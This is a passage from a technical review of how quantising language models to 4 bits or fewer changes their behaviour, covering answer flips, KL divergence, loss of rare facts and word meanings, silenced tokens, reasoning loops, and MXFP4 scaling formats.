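MMLU accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 2.1 points in these copies, so the flip rates show far more change than accuracy does. MT-Bench scores fell in 14 of the 15 copies, by 0.25 points on average. Only two of these falls, both in Llama-2-70B, are larger than the 0.44 points that chance could plausibly produce. An 8-bit GPTQ copy of the same model flipped just 0.26% of its MMLU answers but still scored 0.21 lower on MT-Bench, which gives an idea of how much MT-Bench scores vary by chance.

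Dutta and colleagues propose flips as an easier-to-run substitute for MT-Bench, since copies with more flips usually scored lower on it, but that pattern depends on comparing 8-bit with 4-bit copies. Among the 4-bit copies, the bitsandbytes one had the most flips for all five models, yet the best MT-Bench score for four of them. Flips therefore can't be used to rank 4-bit copies by how well they chat, though they can show that a copy behaves differently from its original.

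These MT-Bench results also bear on whether damage builds up over a conversation. Averaged over the 15 copies, scores fell by 0.14 points on first turns and 0.36 on second turns. Much of this gap comes from Llama-2-70B, whose three copies lost between 0.64 and 0.96 points on second turns and less than 0.3 on first turns. The two larger MT-Bench studies found no such gap for round-to-nearest or AWQ.

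Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's replies and found the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy worse on about 30 of the 80 questions. One prompt gives the opening sentence of a story, and the copy doesn't use it. Another asks only for books published after 1980, and the copy includes one from 1954. They call their assessment subjective, but judging whether a reply follows an explicit instruction depends little on the reader's taste.

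Flips are more common when the model writes out its reasoning. On GSM8K, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-2-70B-chat gained 0.9 points of accuracy, but 18.3% of its answers flipped. At 8 bits, 12.5% flipped. On TriviaQA, where the answer is usually a name or a short phrase, 4.7% flipped at 4 bits.

Very small models change much more. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and asked each copy 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and the 8-bit copy 49.5%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. The 4-bit copy scored only 36.8% and differed from the 8-bit copy on 50.6% of the questions. These differences include changes from one wrong answer to another, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those of Dutta and colleagues. The 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions.

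### How far a copy is from its baseline

Counting flips requires questions with known answers, but calculating the KL divergence requires only the two models' next-token probabilities, p and q. The KL divergence is the average of Σ p · log(p / q) over the positions in a text.

At a single position, the baseline might give three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the quantised copy gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. The third token contributes nothing, so the KL divergence is 0.6 · ln 2 − 0.3 · ln 2 ≈ 0.21 nats. It has this value whether the first token was right, in which case the copy has got worse, or the second was, in which case it has improved.

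KL divergence can detect changes that cancel out in perplexity. A quantised copy may give some tokens of a reference text a higher probability than the baseline did and others a lower one, leaving its perplexity almost unchanged. KL divergence is never negative, so every difference adds to it. Dutta and colleagues found that it ranked their quantised models on MMLU in almost the same order as the flip rate did.

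One experiment illustrates the weakness of perplexity by adding random noise to Llama-2-13B's log-probabilities. Perplexity stays at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of reference tokens that the model ranks first falls from 61.3% to 21.5%. The experiment exaggerates the problem. A real model's probabilities always add up to one, and perplexity can stay exactly level here only because the noisy ones do not. Rescaling them would raise log-perplexity by roughly the KL divergence. At the lowest noise level this was 0.20 nats, which would raise perplexity from 5.70 to about 7.0.

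Nikolić and colleagues found no correlation between KL divergence and benchmark score among the 17 Qwen copies closest to their baseline. Over all 28 copies, a higher divergence went with a lower score, with a rank correlation of −0.72 (−1 would mean that one order is the exact reverse of the other). They found the same pattern in 41 copies of Devstral, a 24B coding model, where the correlation was −0.86 over all the copies and −0.24, not distinguishable from zero, among those closest to the baseline. Most of the overall correlation came from badly damaged copies, many of them at 2 or 3 bits, but people normally choose among copies near the baseline. Fourteen variants of the measurement, including perplexity and the share of matching top tokens, gave much the same result.

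The team explains this by splitting the change in score into an amount and a direction. If V answers flip out of N, and a fraction f of those flips are improvements, then

copy's score = baseline's score + V · (2f − 1) / N

In the example with 1,000 questions, 115 answers switched between right and wrong (V), and 55 of those became right, so f is 55/115, or about 0.48. The other 60 became wrong, a net loss of 5 questions, or 0.5 points. When f is close to one half, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the score hardly changes even if V is large. Among the copies near the baseline, KL divergence closely followed V but had little connection with f.

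The finding is partly circular because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "near-baseline" group where the correlation was no longer significant. They repeated the analysis with all copies that kept at least 99% of the baseline's score and found correlations of −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. But restricting the range of scores in this way weakens any correlation. With 17 copies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.48 to be significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

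In a further test that doesn't depend on that boundary, the team paired one Qwen copy, at 3.9 bits per weight, with each of five others and looked at the programming problems that exactly one of the two solved. Choosing the copy with the lower KL divergence on each problem picked the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The comparison covers a single benchmark, and code may be a hard case for KL divergence because very different programs can do the same job. Nikolić and colleagues recommend using KL divergence to reject damaged copies and task results to choose among the rest.

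### Facts that only one model knows

Other studies from 2026 look for particular kinds of knowledge that quantisation removes. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters to 4 bits. They rotated the activations first, gave each token a single scale and mostly left the weights at 16 bits. The models then answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open without any text to look the answers up in. The next table gives the relative changes for the best settings, together with a W4A4 version that adds GPTQ weights:

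| Model | Perplexity, A4 | TriviaQA, A4 | NQ-Open, A4 | Perplexity, W4A4 | TriviaQA, W4A4 | NQ-Open, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7% | −10% | −15% | +12% | −24% | −31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +16% | −17% | −22% | +20% | −26% | −39% |
| Qwen3-4B | +10% | −13% | −23% | +13% | −19% | −31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6% | −14% | −11% | +9% | −17% | −25% |

With 4-bit activations alone, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% and accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. Perplexity and accuracy are measured in different units, so the gap between these percentages partly depends on how the changes are expressed. Comparing cases with nearly equal perplexity avoids this problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rounding error at a poorly chosen scale and random noise of the same strength gave perplexities of 8.84 and 8.94, but the rounding error lowered the TriviaQA score by 11.6 points and the noise lowered it by 36.1.

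Perplexity could still rank different settings of the same model. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more answers. These settings differed widely in how much damage they did, while the Qwen copies near the baseline were all about equally good, so this result need not conflict with that of Nikolić and colleagues.

Most of the flips here were from right to wrong. Out of 2,000 questions, each model at its best setting lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained between 44 and 58. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that quantisation removes knowledge instead of reshuffling it. The test format may explain part of the imbalance, since a changed answer to an open question can be wrong in many ways. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit Llama-2-70B-chat had about 1.7 losses for every gain on TriviaQA.

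The evidence is firmer that quantised models lose rare facts more readily than common ones. For each question that a model had answered correctly before quantisation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three models also answered it correctly. After quantisation, the models lost 43% to 51% of the answers that none of the others got right. Of the answers that all the others got right, Qwen3-1.7B lost 19% and the other three models lost 6% to 9%. The difference remained when they compared questions on which the model had been equally confident. On CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, the loss was at most 6%, so a user who supplies the relevant text is less likely to be affected.

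Findings on rare facts differ between studies. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell proportionally more on questions about popular people and places than on questions about obscure ones. They used models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which may explain why their result differs from others.

### Words a model can use but not define

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether small models keep the meanings of rare words when quantised. It covered 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, using the GGUF files published for each, down to Q2_K, which uses about 2.6 bits per weight. Each copy had to write sentences containing each of 429 rare words, then define the same words.

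When the 1B Granite 4.0 model was quantised from 16 bits to Q2_K, the share of its attempts that included the requested word fell only from 91% to 89%, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. At 16 bits, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At Q2_K, it wrote that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still produced a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". Including a word is much easier than defining it, because the prompt supplies the word and the scoring program doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense. To separate the effect of a word's rarity from the difficulty of writing definitions, the team also asked for definitions of 100 common words. All eight models below 2 billion parameters lost more correct definitions of rare words than of common ones.

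The damage depends on both the bit-width and the size of the model:

- Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit file, caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. Two smaller models lost 7.6% and 12.5%.
- At 3 bits, most losses in larger models were small, but the 0.35B Granite model lost 47%.
- At Q2_K, the models below 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67%. Most larger ones lost no more than 14%.

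This is therefore a warning about files below 4 bits and very small models. It doesn't show that an ordinary 4-bit copy of a 7B model has lost its knowledge of word meanings.

Perplexity rose in the damaged copies but was a poor guide to the amount of damage. At Q2_K, it rose by 47.6% in the 1B Granite model, which lost 43.6% of its definitions, and by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 3.6%. It did reveal total failure. Three Q2_K files in Ollama's official library produced almost nothing usable, and the perplexity of one rose from 9.04 to 21,797. Singh and colleagues can't tell whether those files are faulty or the models can't be compressed that far. Either way, results from one published file don't necessarily apply to every 4-bit or 2-bit copy of the same model, as the 405B model's IFEval score also shows.

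### Tokens that can no longer come first

Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, looks at the last matrix in the model, called the output head. It has one row of weights, w_t, for each token t. The model multiplies each row by its current internal state h to get that token's score. With greedy decoding, a token can appear only if some state gives it the highest score:

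w_t · h > w_j · h for every other token j

Rounding can make two rows identical. Their tokens then always tie, and neither can win outright. Pappalardo calls such tokens silenced.

Llama-3.2-1B had no silenced tokens at 16 bits. Plain rounding of the head to 8 bits silenced 160 to 284, and 4-bit rounding with a scale for every 32 weights silenced 258 to 289. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost more than 800 tokens at 8 bits, in addition to those already unreachable in the original model. Across all the settings tested, 3,827 of Qwen's silenced tokens belonged to a written language, and only 266 of those were in the Latin alphabet. Korean, Chinese, Thai, Hebrew and Arabic lost the most tokens. The head's rows for tokens that were rare in training tend to lie close together, so rounding merges them more easily.

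These counts alone are weak evidence about quality. Most of the silenced Llama tokens are reserved codes that no user needs. With the Qwen head at 8 bits, 550 of the 2,550 Thai tokens were silenced, but accuracy on a Thai reading test went from 32.1% to 35.3%, a rise within the noise. The model may be able to produce the same text with other tokens, and random sampling can still draw a token that never ranks first. Many 4-bit copies avoid the problem. AWQ, for example, leaves the head at 16 bits and silenced no additional tokens, but GGUF files do quantise the head.

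### What each measure can detect

Multiple-choice accuracy, perplexity and KL divergence are all computed on fixed text, so they miss errors that build up as a model writes. Closed-book questions and definition tasks do require the model to write, but only a phrase or a sentence.

| Measure | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | A broad loss of knowledge or reasoning | One failed ability, or gains and losses that cancel |
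| Accuracy on each benchmark | A failure in a tested ability, such as following instructions | Abilities outside the tests, and whether the file or the method is at fault |
| Perplexity | A broken copy, and large differences between settings of one model | How much rare knowledge is gone, and the benefit of retraining for chat |
| Answer flips | Changed behaviour behind a level score | Which of several 4-bit copies writes better replies |
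| KL divergence | Distance from the baseline, and badly damaged copies | Whether the changes help or hurt |
| Closed-book questions and definitions | Loss of rare facts and meanings | Poor structure, repetition and ignored requests |
| Count of silenced tokens | Tokens that greedy decoding can never produce | Whether anyone needs those tokens |

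## Counting loops and length in long answers

Some of the worst faults in a reply are easy to count. A short program can check how long a reply is, whether it repeats itself and whether it finishes, without a judge or a reference answer. Most studies that count these faults use reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. These models also loop at 16 bits, so each 4-bit count needs a 16-bit count for comparison.

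### Four counts and a loop detector

Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, track several properties of each reply, including:

- the loop rate, which is the share of replies in which some sequence of words keeps recurring
- the limit rate, the share that run on until the software cuts them off at a maximum number of tokens
- the closing rate, the share in which the model ends its reasoning and moves on to an answer
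- the length in tokens, usually averaged over all replies

The share of replies that close their reasoning and the share that hit the length limit can give different impressions of the same model. With 2-bit weights, the team's Qwen3-8B closed its reasoning on 23.6% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and hit the limit on 93.4%. The two shares add up to 117%, so in at least 17% of its replies the model closed its reasoning but then hit the limit while writing the answer. Mean length can also mislead, because a few runaway replies raise it. On three easy tests, 2-bit weights raised the mean reasoning length of Qwen3-32B from 861 tokens to 1,027 but lowered the median from 689 to 492.

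For loops, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, use an exact rule: a reply loops if any sequence of n words occurs in it at least k times. Take this invented piece of reasoning:

> Wait, check the sum. The sum is 12. Wait, check the sum.

Without punctuation, the text has 20 words and therefore 17 overlapping four-word sequences. "Wait check the sum" occurs three times, and the other seven distinct sequences occur twice each. The detector reports a loop with n = 4 and k = 3, but not with n = 5 and k = 3, because no five-word sequence occurs more than twice.

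*Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction of four-token sequences that are repeats, rather than a yes or no. The invented text has 17 such sequences, but only 8 different ones. If the first occurrence of each counts as new, the other 9 are repeats and the score is 0.53.

Pipis and colleagues use a strict setting of n = 30 and k = 20, so a model stuck on a ten-word sentence has to write 220 words before the detector flags it. Looser settings flag too many replies. With n and k both at 10, the loop rate of the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ rises from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra replies that the team checked by hand were false alarms, such as working that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Alimaskina and colleagues look for a 20-token sequence that occurs four times within 1,024 tokens. Their detector flags loops sooner but misses those whose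 repeated block is longer than about 330 tokens. Loop rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### Loops at 16 bits

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, without quantising any of them. With greedy decoding, every model looped on some problems. Within each family, larger models looped less:

| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
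|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The other three models, with 8 billion parameters or more, looped in 43% to 54% of replies. Random sampling made loops rarer in all nine models. Loops were usually more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Two versions of Phi-4 instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it.

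The team traces loops to imperfect learning and gives a simple model of how it happens. Suppose that at some point the training text repeats an earlier remark with probability p and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the model can't tell the correct step from n equally plausible ones. Training then teaches it to give each of those steps a probability of (1 − p) / n, while the easy repetition keeps its full p. Greedy decoding chooses the repetition whenever

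p > (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each possible step forward has a probability of 0.14, which is less than p, so the model repeats itself even though its training text moved forward 70% of the time. The team trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the models did get stuck in loops. Loops also reinforce themselves, because each repetition raises the probability that a model assigns to the next one.

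Text that leads one model into a loop doesn't always trap another. On one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating how to put a pair of letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text up to the start of the loop, and the larger model made progress from there. Both models used greedy decoding. Rounding errors from quantisation might make a model get stuck in a similar way, but the team did not test quantised copies.

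### Longer reasoning at 4 and 3 bits

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a paper from Meta, reports reply lengths for five reasoning models under random sampling. The table gives the change in mean length from the 16-bit baseline, averaged over five tests of mathematics, coding and science. The W4A4 copies also have a 4-bit KV cache.

| Model | W4, GPTQ | W4, AWQ | W4A4 | W3, GPTQ | W3, AWQ |
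|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | +10% | +16% | +34% | +34% | +149% |
| Qwen-7B | +7% | +4% | +55% | +22% | +23% |
| Llama-8B | −1% | +4% | +6% | +33% | +5% |
| Qwen-14B | −4% | −2% | −1% | −3% | +14% |
| QwQ-32B | +2% | +5% | – | +3% | +6% |

When only the weights were quantised to 4 bits, replies grew by about 4% on average, mostly because of the two smallest models. Reply lengths in four 8-bit copies changed by between −4% and +2%, so the 4-bit changes in the three larger models are hardly bigger than noise. The large increases came from 3-bit weights, or from 4-bit activations and cache in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

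Reply length only partly indicates how much accuracy a copy has lost. Across all the copies, those that lost more accuracy tended to write longer replies (rank correlation −0.73). But the 3-bit AWQ copy of Llama-8B lost 14.5 points of accuracy while its replies grew by only 5%.

The team uses "overthinking" for failures in which the model reaches the right answer in its reasoning, then reconsiders it and never settles on it. One task was to write the largest eight-digit base-2 number in base 10. The 16-bit Qwen-1.5B answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ copy also worked out 255, but went on to consider other possible meanings of "eight-digit" and still hadn't finished after about 5,500 tokens.

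A program can't recognise overthinking by matching words, so the team had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers, after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. These are the results for Qwen-1.5B on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Copy | Wrong answers | From overthinking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| W4A4, 4-bit cache | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| W3, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
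| W3, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

Overthinking errors increased in all three quantised copies. In the 3-bit GPTQ copy, however, they rose only in proportion to other errors, so quantisation doesn't always make overthinking a larger share of a model's errors. The team did not classify the errors of copies with only their weights at 4 bits.

The likely cause is the narrow margin that also explains most token flips. On MATH-500, the 3-bit AWQ copy's probabilities differed most from the baseline's where the baseline was least sure of the next token (rank correlation 0.92). Hesitation words such as "Wait" and "But" were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at these uncertain positions as elsewhere, so a small error there can start a new line of reasoning. To test whether the words themselves lengthen the reasoning, the team raised the scores of 50 of them at every step.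 With a strong boost, Qwen-1.5B's replies became about five times as long and its accuracy fell by 31 points. Hesitation words can therefore cause long, failed reasoning, though the boost was much cruder than rounding error.

### Loops at 2 bits

At 2 bits, a model can loop in most of its replies. Alimaskina and colleagues quantised the weights of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GPTQ and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per reply. At 16 bits, the models scored 92.4% and 93.0% on MATH-500. At 2 bits, the 8B model scored 17.2% and looped in 90.2% of its replies, while the 32B model scored 65.0% and looped in 18.0%. A benchmark score at 16 bits is evidently a poor predictor of how much quantisation will degrade a model.

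The team separates loops by whether the model had already written an answer. A loop before any answer suggests the model can't find a way to solve the problem, while in a loop after an answer, the model keeps checking or restating a candidate answer. Both kinds became more common at 2 bits. The 32B model looped mainly on the hardest tests, while the 8B model looped on almost every test, including everyday common-sense questions.

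Alimaskina and colleagues also ran both models in NVFP4, with weights and activations at 4 bits. At 16 bits, both models had closed their reasoning in every reply. In NVFP4, the 8B model did so in 100.0% of replies and the 32B model in 99.9%. Average accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 32B model, so these losses came almost entirely from wrong answers in replies that had finished their reasoning. The W4A4 copies of Qwen-1.5B and 7B did much worse in the Meta team's tests, but the two studies used different models and number formats, and either or both could explain the gap.

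Sukthanker and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of three precisions. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 262 hardest problems in MATH-500, with greedy decoding and a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Weights | Accuracy | Repetition score | Replies at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.1% | 0.39 | 27% |
| 4-bit | 67.6% | 0.41 | 32% |
| 2-bit | 40.5% | 0.67 | 54% |

The score also counts the short phrases and expressions that mathematical working often repeats, so a score of 0.39 at 16 bits doesn't mean that 39% of the replies looped. The score barely changed from 16 to 4 bits. The limit rate rose by 5 points, but that could be chance, since the interval is about 8 points either way if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The jump at 2 bits is far too large to be chance.

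In a smaller run on 40 of the problems, the 4-bit copy hit the limit exactly as often as the baseline and used fewer hesitation words, 12.4 per 1,000 tokens against 15.5. A copy labelled 2-bit used 32.2 per 1,000. But that copy replaced groups of weights with entries from lookup tables and took up 7.23 bits per weight with the tables included, so its result isn't evidence about true 2-bit storage.

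The token limit affects all these figures. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on a science test with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model answered more questions correctly, while the 2-bit copy wrote much more but its accuracy barely improved. A low limit cuts runaway replies short, which makes a damaged copy seem to need less compute than it does.

### When the 4-bit part is the model's memory

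In some recent models, most attention layers have no growing KV cache. Each keeps a recurrent state, a matrix of fixed size that the model updates after every token. Storing that matrix in 4 bits is riskier than storing the weights in 4 bits, because the software rounds it again at every step. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, describe how the error develops:

E_t = A_t · E_{t−1} + ε_t

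Here E_t is the total error after token t, ε_t is the new rounding error, and A_t is the part of the update that carries the old state forward. A_t can't enlarge the old error, but it may shrink it only slowly. For example, if each step keeps 99% of the old error and adds a new random error, the total settles at about seven times the error of a single step.

Yao and colleagues tested this on Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct, keeping the weights at 16 bits and rounding the state to plain 4-bit integers. On AIME 2026, replies averaged 63,400 tokens against a limit of 65,536, and accuracy fell from 68.3% to zero. On HMMT, another mathematics contest, replies averaged 64,200 tokens and accuracy fell from 45.1% to zero. Nearly every reply must have run to the limit or close to it. The team measured length but did not count loops, so the replies may have been long without being repetitive.

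Using 4 bits does not by itself explain this failure. The team's own method, which gives more precision to the parts of the state that hold errors longest, uses an average of 4.3 bits per value. It scored 59.2% on AIME with replies of roughly normal length. Reducing the weights to 4 bits with AWQ while leaving the state at full precision lowered the model's average score over seven tests by 2.6 points.

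### Other compression, and how far 4 bits are to blame

Quantisation is only one way to shrink a model, and Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, separates its effect from that of pruning. The model, Ornith-1.5-122B, has 256 routed experts in each layer. Jha compared the full model at 4 and 2 bits with a 2-bit version that kept only 64 experts per layer, each identical to its counterpart in the full 2-bit file. All three wrote programs for 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

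| Copy | Problems solved | Replies at the limit | In a loop at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, all experts | 110 | 8 | 0 |
| 2-bit, all experts | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| 2-bit, a quarter of the experts | 71 | 44 | 44 |

Removing experts caused all 44 loops. The full copies ran out of tokens 8 and 11 times, but never while repeating themselves word for word, though they may have repeated ideas in different words. Jha has no 16-bit figures, so the table can't show whether 4-bit weights lengthened the reasoning. The 4-bit weights can't have added many loops, though, because the full copies had none. With 120 problems, zero loops is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

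Another model, Laguna-S-2.1, showed the same contrast at 4 bits. With only a quarter of its experts, it ended in a loop in 220 of 293 attempts, while with all of them it never did. Someone who downloads a pruned 4-bit file and sees it loop could easily blame the quantisation instead of the pruning.

Jha and Alimaskina and colleagues tested very different models and tasks, which may explain why Jha's result at 2 bits seems to contradict theirs. Jha's model has 122 billion parameters and worked on easy and medium programming problems. The Qwen3 model that looped most has 8 billion, and even at 2 bits the 32B version closed its reasoning in over 99% of replies to school mathematics and simple science questions.

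Looping is therefore mostly a problem below 4 bits, and it is worst in small models on hard tasks. In studies that reduced only the weights to 4 bits and compared the results with a 16-bit control, reasoning got somewhat longer in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and changed little in larger ones. Reducing activations, cache or recurrent state to 4 bits can do much more harm, but the NVFP4 and STEPQuant results show that a suitable format or method avoids most of it.

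### From reasoning to ordinary chat

These findings apply most directly to chat models that reason before they answer. Other chat replies are usually much shorter, so a loop has less time to start. Kimi-Linear with its plain 4-bit state still scored 57.4% on MMLU, where answers are short, compared with 71.2% at full precision. It scored 0% on AIME, but AIME is also much harder, so length can't be the whole explanation.

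Models trained only for chat may also loop less. On the AIME problems, Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Phi-4 hardly looped, even when as few as 10 repeats counted as a loop, while its reasoning versions looped in more than 40% of replies. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did loop, and none of these prompts was a conversation.

The detectors need adjusting for chat. One that looks for repeated 30-word sequences misses a list that repeats one entry under changing numbers, because the numbers prevent long exact repeats. It would also miss the Llama-2 answer about the bridge in Vega, whose points were nearly identical. A detector that looks for shorter sequences would catch both, but it would also flag good lists whose items all start the same way. Length is harder to interpret too, because quantisation can make replies shorter, as Jemin Lee and colleagues found on reasoning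 questions.

Few counts come from chat-style prompts, but those in *A Calibrated Instrument* and *Jagged Robustness* fit the same pattern. The damage appeared at 3 bits in an 8-billion-parameter model and at 4 bits in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

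## Fixes that need no retraining

Much of the damage from 4-bit quantisation comes from rounding activations, and engineers can reduce it without retraining the model. Finer scales, better rounding or a few extra bits where they help most make the errors smaller. Other fixes change only how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, which can stop the model repeating itself but can't restore what rounding removed.

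### How standard MXFP4 clips its largest values

The standard rule for MXFP4 calculates a block's power-of-two scale from the largest magnitude in the block, rounding the logarithm down to a whole number:

scale = 2^(⌊log₂ max|x|⌋ − 2)

Dividing a block by this scale always puts its largest value between 4 and 8, but FP4 can't represent anything above 6. Values above 6 are stored as 6, so the largest value can lose up to a quarter of its size. If the largest values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this happens in about 42% of blocks.

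Lee and colleagues, who designed the AMXFP4 format, illustrate the problem with 1,024 evenly spaced numbers from −4.9 to 31 in a single block. The base-2 logarithm of 31 is 4.95, which rounds down to 4, so the scale is 2² = 4. Dividing 31 by 4 gives 7.75, which the grid clips to 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. The table compares this with two other ways of setting the scale:

| Scale | Value of the scale | 31 comes back as | Positive values available up to there |
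|---|---|---|---|
| Power of two, rounded down (standard) | 4 | 24 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 |
| Power of two, rounded to nearest | 8 | 32 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 |
| 8-bit floating-point (FP8) | 5 | 30 | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15, 20, 30 |

Rounding the exponent to the nearest whole number prevents the clipping, but it can leave the top of the grid unused and make the steps coarser. The ideal scale here is 31 / 6 ≈ 5.17, and the nearest FP8 scale is 5.

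The rule for the scale has a large effect on a real model. These are Llama-2-7B's perplexities on Wikipedia text with weights and activations in blocks of 32, compared with 5.47 at 16 bits:

| Scale | One scale per block | Separate scales for positive and negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Power of two, rounded down (standard) | 11.15 | 11.36 |
| Power of two, rounded to nearest | 7.83 | 7.46 |
| FP8 with two mantissa bits | 6.49 | 6.22 |
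| 16-bit | 6.21 | 6.00 |

Replacing the standard scale with an FP8 scale removes 82% of the rise in perplexity. Using smaller blocks instead doesn't help, because there are then more blocks, each with its own largest value to clip. With the standard scale, Mistral-7B's perplexity rises from 8.5 with blocks of 128 to 10.4 with blocks of 16.

An FP8 scale also needs enough range. Lee and colleagues tried the FP8 type that NVFP4 uses, which has three mantissa bits, but without NVFP4's second scale for the whole tensor. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose from 5.25 to 6,050, so they chose a type with two mantissa bits and a wider range.

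### Separate scales for positive and negative numbers

Small blocks limit the effect of outliers, but their values are often lopsided. Positive and negative values roughly balance over a whole activation vector but often don't within a block of 32 neighbours, just as the average of a small sample usually strays further from the true mean than that of a large one. In the example, the standard scale stores every negative number as −2 or −4, so five of the seven negative codes go unused.

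AMXFP4 (the A stands for "asymmetric") gives each block one FP8 scale for its positive values and another for its negative ones:

x̂ = s₊ · q if q is positive, and s₋ · q if q is negative

In the example, s₊ is 5 and s₋ is 0.875. The negative side now has all seven of its values, from −0.44 to −5.25, and the positive side keeps its seven. The second scale adds 8/32 of a bit per value, so the format takes 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4.

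On activations from one layer of Llama-2-7B, separate scales cut FP4's mean squared error by a third, from 0.00117 to 0.00079. This is still well above the 0.00048 of Lee and colleagues' reference, a near-optimal method that places the sixteen values where the data are densest, though they describe the result as close to the ideal.

AMXFP4 needs no sample text, unlike competing rotation methods. When Lee and colleagues calibrated one of these, SpinQuant, on newspaper text instead of Wikipedia, its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.25 to 7.11. But AMXFP4 needs new hardware. When a chip multiplies two numbers, the signs of both determine which pair of scales applies, and current chips have no circuit for this. The team emulated the format in software and designed a multiplying unit to estimate the hardware it would require.

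AMXFP4 is estimated to need about 10% more resources than MXFP4 with FP8 scales, and 25% more than MXFP4 with power-of-two scales, on a measure that combines chip area and memory. On a measure that combines power and area, it needs 23% more than the FP8-scale version.

### Chat recovers further than knowledge

Lee and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat-7B on MT-Bench with both weights and activations at 4 bits. In the table, "MXFP4-PoT" is the copy that wrote the reply about the bridge in Vega. It rounds its scales' exponents to nearest, so its scores don't show how well a copy that strictly followed the standard would chat.

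| Category | 16-bit | MXFP4-PoT | MXFP4 with FP8 scale | AMXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9.25 | 4.30 | 7.20 | 8.20 |
| Roleplay | 7.20 | 4.05 | 7.03 | 5.98 |
| Reasoning | 4.65 | 2.35 | 3.95 | 4.50 |
| Mathematics | 2.55 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| Coding | 3.30 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 3.05 |
| Extraction | 5.55 | 1.55 | 4.35 | 5.16 |
| STEM | 8.93 | 5.23 | 7.53 | 7.70 |
| Humanities | 9.58 | 5.15 | 8.53 | 8.70 |
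| Overall | 6.38 | 3.22 | 5.25 | 5.73 |

The power-of-two copy lost 3.16 points overall. The FP8 scale recovered 2.03 points, and separate scales recovered another 0.48. With 80 questions, chance can move an overall score by about 0.44 points, so the benefit of the FP8 scale is clear, but the extra benefit of separate scales is borderline. The paper describes MXFP4's losses as severe in every category. That fits the power-of-two copy but not the copy with an FP8 scale, which lost only 0.17 points in roleplay.

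AMXFP4 scored higher than MXFP4 with an FP8 scale in every category except roleplay, where it scored 1.05 points lower. Each category has ten questions, so that drop could be chance. Overall, AMXFP4 still scored 0.65 points below the baseline, a gap larger than the noise, so Lee and colleagues' description of it as "close to the baseline" is a little generous.

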